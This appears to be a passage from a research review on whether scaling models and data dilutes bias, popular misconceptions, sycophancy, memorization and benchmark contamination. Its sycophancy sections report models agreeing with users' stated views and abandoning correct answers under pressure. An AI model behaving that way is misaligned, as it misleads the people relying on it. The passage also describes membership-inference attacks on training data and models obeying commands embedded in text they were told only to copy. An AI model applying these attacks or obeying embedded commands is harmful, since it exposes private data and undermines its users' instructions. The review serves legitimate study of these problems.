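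The source of the data made a clearer difference, at least for gender. Among large models trained on 400 million pairs, CLIP had a gender skew for crime of 0.23 on FairFace and 0.20 on PATA, while OpenCLIP had 2.18 and 3.10. The effect of model size also depended on the source. The large CLIP had less of this skew than the small one on both tests, but the large OpenCLIP had more than the small one in three of four comparisons.

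Ghate and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much closer a model places one group than another to pleasant words or pictures, and divided the difference by its standard deviation to get an effect size. They then regressed the effect size on dataset family, model design, number of parameters and amount of data. Dataset family had a significant effect, but the number of parameters and the amount of data did not. Each family comes in only a few sizes, so the regression may not have cleanly separated the effect of a dataset's size from that of its source. Even so, the result does not support the hope that more data reduces bias or the claim that it increases bias.

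Ghate and colleagues also found that datasets filtered for quality tended to produce more bias. Effect sizes were highest for DFN, a collection chosen by a neural network trained to pick good pairs. They were 0.608 above those for Conceptual 12M, whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word for "person". The researchers write in the abstract that bias often rises with a model's performance, but the strongest correlations are for preferring flowers to insects and musical instruments to weapons. Most correlations for race and age were not significant.

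The best evidence that more data helps comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026). It tested 194 public models of 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters for reliance on shortcuts, which are features that usually go with the right answer but don't determine it. In one test, the model has to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men are rare in the photographs, so a model that uses gender as a clue will misjudge them. In the other, it has to identify the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object may be misleading. Each model's score is its accuracy on the group it handles worst.

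| Rank correlation with | General accuracy (ImageNet) | Worst group, blond hair | Worst group, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models trained on more data did better on all three tests, but increasing model size did not help with the harder shortcut. Newer models often have both more parameters and better data, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model had higher general accuracy in 25 of them but a lower blond-hair score in 16. The researchers had no equally clean test of the amount of data. Among models trained on unfiltered web samples, the average blond-hair score rose from 52.7% with about a billion pairs to 82.1% with 12.8 billion, although the models themselves also varied. The car score did not improve.

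This study measures something different from Ghate and colleagues' study, so its findings don't necessarily contradict theirs, even though models trained on the larger version of DFN had the best average score on the blond-hair test. More data gives a model more pictures of blond men, so it can learn to recognize them, but it doesn't make captions about a group more pleasant. Only the blond-hair test involves people, so the hopeful result applies to errors on a rare group and not to stereotypes.

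More varied data doesn't necessarily reduce stereotyping either. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, and its results went against the intuition that training in many languages reduces bias.

### From the data to the model

If a model's associations follow the proportions in its training data, a bigger sample with the same proportions should leave them unchanged. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that associations do follow those proportions. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

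They then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Relative to their share of the whole dataset, men appeared in these pictures 57% more often, Black people 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. These race labels are uncertain, but the classifier agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

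To connect the data with the models, the researchers took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures in the data that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with how strongly a CLIP model associated the word with pictures of women. A straight line fitted to the two measures explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in the model's bias, depending on the test pictures. A similar fit explained 64% and 63% for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

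Girrbach and colleagues' results suggest that a bigger sample with the same proportions would leave the bias unchanged, but they did not test this by varying the amount of data. Their straight-line fit also leaves 30% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and the same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few role words occurred with people who were not White. They cite the face study and *Data Matters Most* as showing that the larger LAION dataset increased bias, but neither study's results support so firm a claim.

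More data could strengthen a stereotype even if the share of stereotyped examples stays the same, because a model needs many examples to learn a faint pattern. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models' judgments of faces with people's first impressions. Only models trained on the largest dataset made humanlike judgments of traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness. The more widely people shared a bias, the more strongly it appeared in the models.

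### Language models before and after post-training

Research on language models is more informative about the effects of model scale, since developers often train several sizes on similar data. But post-training complicates the results by changing what a chatbot will say about social groups, a problem the CLIP studies mostly don't have.

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi et al., 2022) reported the largest early comparison, from a collection of more than 200 tests called BIG-bench. Bias typically increased with model size when the context was ambiguous. For example, a question might mention a man and a woman outside an office and ask which of them is the secretary. The fair answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model that has learned the web's patterns well will strongly favor one of them. When the context was narrow and clear, bias could fall with size,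 since larger models are better at using the information they have. The right prompt could also reduce bias. Most of these models had little or no post-training, so the results mainly reflect pretraining and size.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that larger models processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice, but their covert prejudice was stronger. They measured overt prejudice by asking models to describe Black people. To measure covert prejudice, they presented texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like.

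In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and when asked to sentence a defendant for murder, they chose death in 27.7% of cases, against 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Training on human feedback, a common form of post-training, did not close the gap between overt and covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the training superficially hid the models' racism. A likely reason is that human raters notice an insulting statement about a group, but not a small difference between answers to two people who write differently.

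In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbots, including GPT-4. They adapted a method from psychology in which the model must assign one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, to each word in a list that mixes terms for home and work. The chatbots did well on standard tests that ask about bias openly, yet showed stereotyped associations across race, gender, religion and health. When they had to choose between two people for a task, their decisions followed similar patterns. Forcing a choice can exaggerate a weak preference, and because all eight chatbots had been through post-training, the study cannot separate its effect from that of size. The results do show that passing an explicit test is poor evidence that the underlying associations are gone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and neither study establishes how strong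 these biases are in the much more capable models of late 2026.

Scale can also help a model correct its answers. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested models of up to 175 billion parameters after varying amounts of training on human feedback. They asked questions in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a request to reason first. The ability to follow the instruction appeared at about 22 billion parameters and generally improved with both model size and feedback training. Larger models had apparently learned more about what people mean by discrimination, as well as more stereotypes.

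The correction could overshoot. In a simulated decision about law students, the largest model favored White students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points with a plain prompt, but favored Black students by 7 points with the instruction and the reasoning. The method also depends on someone prompting for fairness and on the model detecting where bias might enter, which is harder when the only sign of a person's race is the way they write.

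## Do larger models repeat fewer human errors?

Models trained only to predict text did not become more truthful about popular misconceptions as they grew, and on the best-known test they became less truthful. Later changes in training reversed that trend but have not removed a related fault, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

### Why better prediction can bring more mistakes

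The expectation that larger models will generally perform better is well documented. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier work on scaling laws as showing that lower prediction loss leads to better performance on a wide variety of tasks. We can only infer that anyone expected larger models to repeat fewer popular misconceptions, and the researchers who first tested this predicted the opposite.

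Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) pointed out in *TruthfulQA* that a model can give a false answer because it has learned its training text badly or because it has learned it well. OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to multiply 1241 by 123, gave 14812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned the rules of multiplication, and a larger model should do better. But if most people who write about a subject get it wrong, a model that predicts their writing well will get it wrong too. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has high probability given the training text.

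A model lowers its training loss by repeating human errors as often as they appear in its training text. Suppose 70% of web passages about breaking a mirror mention seven years of bad luck and 30% mention only broken glass. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on these passages. A model that matches the 70% and 30% proportions has the lowest possible loss, 0.61. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 95% would have a loss of 2.11, so further training would make the superstition more probable again. If the model that matches the proportions always outputs its most probable answer, it will mention bad luck every time, although 30% of the passages do not.

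More text from the same web would not change the 70%, and a mistake that many people share does not cancel out the way random labels do.

### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Human judges counted a model's answer as true if it asserted nothing false. Because this made "No comment" a true answer, the judges also recorded whether each answer was informative.

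| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of 250 sampled questions. The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, gave true answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

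The first column shows the famous result, and the last one qualifies it. True but uninformative answers contributed 22.8 of the smallest model's 37 points but only 2.2 of the largest model's, which accounts for the whole decline. Larger models made more false statements mainly because they made more statements. About a fifth of informative answers were true at every size, so scale did not improve the accuracy of what the models asserted.

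Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid answering. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a related GPT-Neo model with 125 million, and no model in the study did significantly better than random guessing.

Lin and colleagues screened some of their questions to keep those that the largest GPT-3 got wrong, which biased the results against that model. On the 380 questions they had not screened, it still had a lower average truth score (0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the smallest model (0.378). Truth scores fell similarly with size among the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which played no part in the screening. The larger models did better than the smaller ones when the researchers changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, so odd phrasing can't be the main cause.

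This is a failure of dilution in the strict sense, at least for model scale, because the flaw was in the training text and adding parameters did not weaken its effect. The experiment doesn't show what more data would do, since it did not vary the amount of text on its own.

### Later models and later criticism

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues added results for newer models. In three families, truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes, but each developer had changed something besides size. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences, DeepMind had filtered Gopher's pretraining data more heavily for quality, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this training, Anthropic's model became less truthful with size, as in the original results. The improvement with size was also very slow.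 Lin and colleagues extended InstructGPT's trend in a straight line and calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score 48% on the multiple-choice version, against 95% for a person. They expected faster progress in practice and warned that they had only three data points per model.

High scores on the test have since become hard to interpret. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier that looked only at surface features of the answers told true from false with 68.9% accuracy, so the paper produced a cleaned version of the test with 476 questions. *HalluLens* (2025) points to wrong or outdated reference answers, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that test questions have leaked into training data. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the question of whether truthfulness tests merely track general capability and computing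 power.

These criticisms weaken claims of progress more than they weaken the 2021 finding. Surface clues help a model choose between answers written by someone else, but the main results came from answers the models wrote themselves. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, which is much less than the gap between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

### Agreement with the user

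Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is correct. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested it with questions written by language models, in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) adds that large models already did this after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed it. That was surprising because sycophancy is usually attributed to human raters rewarding agreement.

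Later results conflict on whether larger models are more sycophantic. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that both size and instruction tuning increased sycophancy in Google's PaLM models, up to 540 billion parameters. The models endorsed wrong sums if the user did, although they rejected the same sums otherwise. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models and reported a conflicting result in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Two of OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining, agreed with the user 56.7% and 52.6% of the time, where 50% would show no tendency to agree. Only some later models with instruction tuning clearly took the user's side.

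Yao and colleagues attribute part of the wider disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. A model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than the lead of its original answer. If the right answer leads by 3 units of log-odds and the claim shifts the model by 2, the model keeps its answer, but the same shift would change the answer if the lead were 1. Post-training tends to increase the lead, so a finished chatbot may change its answer less often than its base model even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

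They measured the two quantities separately in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection such as "Are you sure?". Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did.

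Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated the 2022 opinion test at each stage of training for three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time after pretraining and 92% to 94% at the end of training. On another test, all three finished models abandoned correct answers under pressure less often than their base versions did. Training on human preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the rise on the opinion test came earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, though one model's largest increase came in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

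Sycophancy that post-training adds is not a failure of dilution, because the developer introduced it after pretraining. Sycophancy already present in base models could be such a failure if it comes from the way people write online, but the evidence that it grows with model size depends on the model family.

There is also no good evidence that sycophancy is steadily declining. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, in which a user faces a decision and leans one way. All of the models, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.766). This is a mild form of sycophancy, since a supporting argument can be sound.

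Other measurements give mixed results. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. According to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian outlet TechInsider, Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, after 16 months on average, but that sycophancy was one of three that had grown. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell steeply with size among small models that score pictures of fantasy characters (r = −0.96), although the reported statistics imply a sample of only six models.

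Developers' choices probably matter more than model size. In April 2025, OpenAI released a fine-tuning update to GPT-4o that made it notably sycophantic. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company later acknowledged that it had no deployment tests tracking sycophancy.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

TruthfulQA was an early case of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. To find more cases, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. It drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organizers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just because of a quirk in the public models. They gave no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in practice.

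They proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the prompt | 4 | Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model prefers "fonder" |
| The model imitates errors in its training text | 1 | The model rejects a valid argument that people also tend to reject |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, the model picks "dog" |
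| Correct examples in the prompt share a misleading pattern | 2 | The model judges a bet by how it turned out, not by the odds |

Modus Tollens, in the second row, is the task closest to TruthfulQA. Suppose that if Maria has a pet, she has a dog, and that she has no dog. It follows that she has no pet, and the model has to say whether such a conclusion is correct. People often get this form of argument wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake. Smaller models scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%.

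The small models were probably not reasoning well. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that always agreed would score perfectly. The collapse suggests that larger models had begun to respond to the argument itself and were getting it wrong. McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that the larger models had learned the mistake from people. This is plausible, but nobody traced the mistake to particular training text. GPT-4 later scored close to 100%.

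If that explanation is right, Modus Tollens is a real failure of dilution over the range of model sizes in the contest. The other ten tasks show only that scale did not help. For example, the proverb "absence makes the heart grow fonder" is not an error in the training text, and misleading examples in a prompt are not a flaw in the training data.

### Where the trend reversed

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reran all 11 tasks on PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance was U-shaped, falling with model size and then rising again. On one, a set of repetitive algebra questions, performance improved throughout. On the remaining four, it still got worse with size.

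Wei and colleagues propose that each task contains an easier distractor task, as in the beagle question. A small model can't handle the format, so it guesses and is right about half the time. A medium-sized model connects beagles with dogs but overlooks the word "not", so its accuracy falls below half. A large enough model handles both the connection and the "not", and its accuracy rises again. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

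Performance that follows a U shape can still end up poor. On the negated questions, PaLM recovered only slightly, and the largest model still scored below the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about two other tasks that Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped, including the one about altered quotations, on which GPT-4 scored below random guessing and below every GPT-3 model. Trends can also reverse for the worse. When a prompt told models to copy sentences and ignore any commands inside them, performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then declined, as the models became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

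Small changes to the prompt often helped more than increasing model size. With one solved example in the prompt, PaLM's scaling curves became U-shaped on three of the four remaining tasks and flat on the fourth. When the example also included the reasoning behind the answer, PaLM models of every size scored close to 100% on Modus Tollens.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them write more. This increases test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Test-time compute is another quantity that can grow without reducing errors, but these failures are not failures of dilution, because longer reasoning adds no data, parameters or training.

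Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, deliberately built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. But longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic and had little effect on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) followed up by having models answer each question five times and comparing the shorter answers with the longer ones. With ordinary prompts, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on two benchmarks and higher accuracy on two others. When the prompt also contained misleading material, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark and for every model. This comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because being misled may cause a model to write more.

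Other work from 2026 suggests that longer reasoning helps only up to a point, which depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts that point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones, beyond which extra reasoning becomes harmful. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which a model reaches the right answer, re-examines it, and follows a longer path to a wrong one.

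Longer reasoning does not seem to reduce sycophancy either. Conlon and Schwardmann ran three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, and the share of arguments that supported the user changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

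## When has scale diluted a problem as expected?

Adding training text has diluted memorization when researchers kept the model's size and the number of copies of each passage fixed. This result and those on random label noise are the best-documented cases of successful dilution. The benefit depends heavily on both conditions, and in some of the same experiments it disappeared when the model grew with the data.

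### The same passages in a larger corpus

To separate memorization from good guessing, *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used book passages, Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. It also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that overlapped with the planted text, so that the counts would be accurate.

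They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each size on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The larger corpus consisted of the smaller one plus more text, none of it planted. Both therefore contained the same 79.9 million tokens of planted text, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

At the same duplication count, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. This held on nearly all the tests, including the probability the model assigned to a passage and whether it could fill in a missing detail of a biography. The 100-billion-token corpus still gave little protection. Sixteen copies of a biography let an attacker who knew the rest of it infer the missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy, and a single copy of the test questions raised the model's accuracy on three test sets.

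Wei and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the frequency of sensitive text relative to the size of the corpus determines the risk. Their experiment shows that adding data lowers the risk when the number of copies is fixed, but it doesn't show that only relative frequency matters. Testing that would require comparing corpora with the same relative frequency, such as 10 copies in 100 billion tokens and 50 copies in 500 billion.

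They give exact figures by duplication count for membership inference, which means working out from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method guesses that texts with a lower loss were. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text that the model never saw, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the scores after training on 500 billion tokens:

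| Copies | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

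The scores for a single copy are no better than noise, since an 8-billion-parameter model that had never seen the planted text scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same tests. At 64 copies, however, the method was almost always right about the larger model.

For biographies and book passages, the larger model scores about as high at 16 copies as the smaller model does at 64, and for test questions it scores higher. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters therefore increased a text's detectability about as much as quadrupling its copies did, or more. A developer who enlarges the corpus and the model together loses some of the protection that the larger corpus provides.

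Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. They acknowledge that 500 billion tokens is far fewer than the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. More data should help further if the number of copies of the sensitive text stays fixed, but none of their runs tested that range.

### Leaked test questions

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues challenge what they call the common assumption that a benchmark, or standard test, is invalid if even a few of its questions leak into training data. They planted questions from seven benchmarks in training data, with 4 to 144 copies of each, and held back 10,000 others. They measured the effect of a leak as the model's accuracy on the planted questions minus its accuracy on the held-back ones.

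More data alone removed the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but made no detectable difference at 15 times that amount. Increasing the model's size while holding the data fixed made the effect stronger. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in a 1.6-billion-parameter model.

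Bordt and colleagues then increased both together, giving each model its compute-optimal amount of text. These were the accuracies:

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

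From the smallest model to the largest, the training text grew about 13-fold, so the share of leaked text fell to about a thirteenth of its original level. Yet the gain from four copies rose from 6 points to nearly 16 before leveling off. The gain from 144 copies did shrink, from 54 points to 43, but only because the models already answered nearly all of those questions correctly and were getting better at the held-back ones. So dilution failed here when the model grew in proportion to the data.

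Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a similar result when models had to write out solutions to competition math problems. Under compute-optimal training, larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test problems. Training for up to 16 times longer on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Loss on the test problems rose in heavily contaminated models while it fell in clean ones. The models were very small, with 34 to 344 million parameters, and each setting had one training run.

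### Text seen only early in training

Forgetting explains much of the benefit of extra data. Bordt and colleagues gave a 124-million-parameter model all the leaked questions during a short early stretch of training, then continued with clean text. After about 2.5 billion more tokens, the compute-optimal amount for this model, the leaked questions still raised accuracy at every level of repetition. After five times as much, even questions repeated 144 times no longer raised it. When the later text was the same 100 million tokens repeated, rather than new text, the model did not fully forget the questions.

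*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect of leaked questions fades with further training, but less completely. After training for the same multiple of the compute-optimal amount, questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect.

The test on a larger model used OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as a smaller version, OLMo-1B, and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. If that holds more widely, a larger model needs proportionally more clean text after the exposure, so increasing the data in proportion to model size won't make it forget within a smaller fraction of its training.

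Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the direct contribution of an earlier update by (1 − γλ). With illustrative values of γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of that contribution remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this, and it also occurred without weight decay. Using the weight decay calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. These estimates are extrapolated from the training settings rather than based on tests of what either model remembers.

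The timing runs in *HUBBLE* extend the result to private and copyrighted text. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with the planted text confined to one half or one quarter of training. A model given the text only in the first quarter had not memorized it by the end of training, while one given it only in the last quarter memorized more than a model given it throughout. The researchers therefore advise developers to place sensitive text early, but a developer who knows which text is sensitive could often remove it instead. The runs also used only the smaller model, and larger models generally retain more of what they memorize.

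Text that a model seems to have forgotten may still influence it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), Kocyigit and Yildirim trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of a math test and a programming test in the first 2 billion. By the end of the run, these models scored almost no better on the tests than clean models, which were trained without the copies. Both sets of models then received the same clean post-training on related problems. In all but one case, the contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 percentage points. The exact gaps are uncertain because the error bars leave out variation between training runs, but a test straight after pretraining would not have shown these gaps.

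Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on related problems had the opposite effect in heavily contaminated models, raising their loss on the leaked test. Their models were much smaller and had seen the leaked problems throughout pretraining, so the two studies don't show when post-training restores a model's recall of leaked text and when it weakens it.

Bordt and colleagues also warn against applying their results to privacy, because models may forget benchmark questions differently from random strings or details that identify a person. *HUBBLE* partly addresses this with its biographies, but only at one model size.

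### A limited amount of storage

A model can memorize only a limited amount about particular examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this capacity in bits. It defines a text as memorized to the extent that the model allows a shorter encoding of the text than general knowledge of the language does. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any reduction in length must come from memorization.

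The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each sequence 704. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

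One of the models had 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 random sequences. If it trained on 360,000 sequences, it could store an average of only 70 of the 704 bits in each. On real text with the duplicates removed, memorization per example also fell as the training set grew, and it rose with model size. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage when given its first 32 tokens. With large enough training sets, they completed training passages no more often than new ones, so the remaining successes came from prediction rather than memorization.

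This implies that a model with N parameters can store about 3.6N bits. If it trains on the compute-optimal 20N tokens, its capacity averages 3.6N/20N = 0.18 bits per token, so compute-optimal scaling leaves the average unchanged. At the current median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for smaller models, the average falls to about 0.0035 bits. By this simple estimate, dilution comes from training a model on more text than is compute-optimal for its size.

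A model that memorizes little of its training data on average can still memorize a particular passage, because it need not divide its capacity evenly. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could store about 31 gigabytes, while the plain text of a novel usually takes up less than one megabyte. Llama 3.1 70B could therefore memorize nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* while storing almost nothing from a typical web page.

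The capacity figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also comes from tiny models trained for a million updates. On a dataset of 36,000 sequences, that means tens of thousands of passes, whereas large models see most text about once. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that estimates of bits per parameter apply to a specific dataset size. In its experiments, the width a model needed for perfect memorization grew only with the logarithm of the number of items. The figure is therefore more useful as evidence that capacity is limited than as a constant to apply to any model.

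### Finding one document in a very large training set

If training on a large corpus leaves little trace of each document in the model, outsiders should struggle to tell whether a particular document was in the corpus. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods of detecting this on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 (0.5 is chance) for almost every type of text, with computer code the main exception.

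They attribute this partly to the size of the training set and to training for only about one pass over it. During training, the methods' success rose early, then gradually fell as the models saw more text. Success also rose with more passes over the data and, slightly, with model size. For the best method on the full dataset, the AUC rose from 0.511 at 160 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion.

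Overlap between documents was another cause, but it doesn't protect anyone's privacy. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also occurred inside it. The methods also tended to classify a training document as new if the researchers changed a few of its words, even though the altered version might reveal the same information.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attack compares the target model with 128 others trained on different random samples of the same data, which shows how a text's loss normally changes when that text is in the training set. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When models made one pass over a compute-optimal dataset, the attack's AUC never reached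 0.7.

When the data grew with the model, the attack's AUC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. The researchers had expected the attack to work about equally well at every size because the data and model grew together. On a fixed dataset of about 8.3 million examples, success rose steadily with model size. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was higher after two passes over half the data (0.744) than after one pass over all of it (0.620). The low scores therefore depend on training conditions as well as on the size of the corpus.

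Morris and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which the success of membership inference depends on the ratio of a model's capacity to the number of training examples. When they tested the law on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, membership inference scored close to the predicted values, where 50% is chance. It scored 95.9% with 19 million examples (95% predicted), 71.1% with 77 million (75%) and 54.6% with 171 million (55%). The law predicts scores near chance for an average document in today's heavily trained models. It also implies that increasing capacity and data by the same factor leaves the success of membership inference unchanged. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly this result but did not find it.

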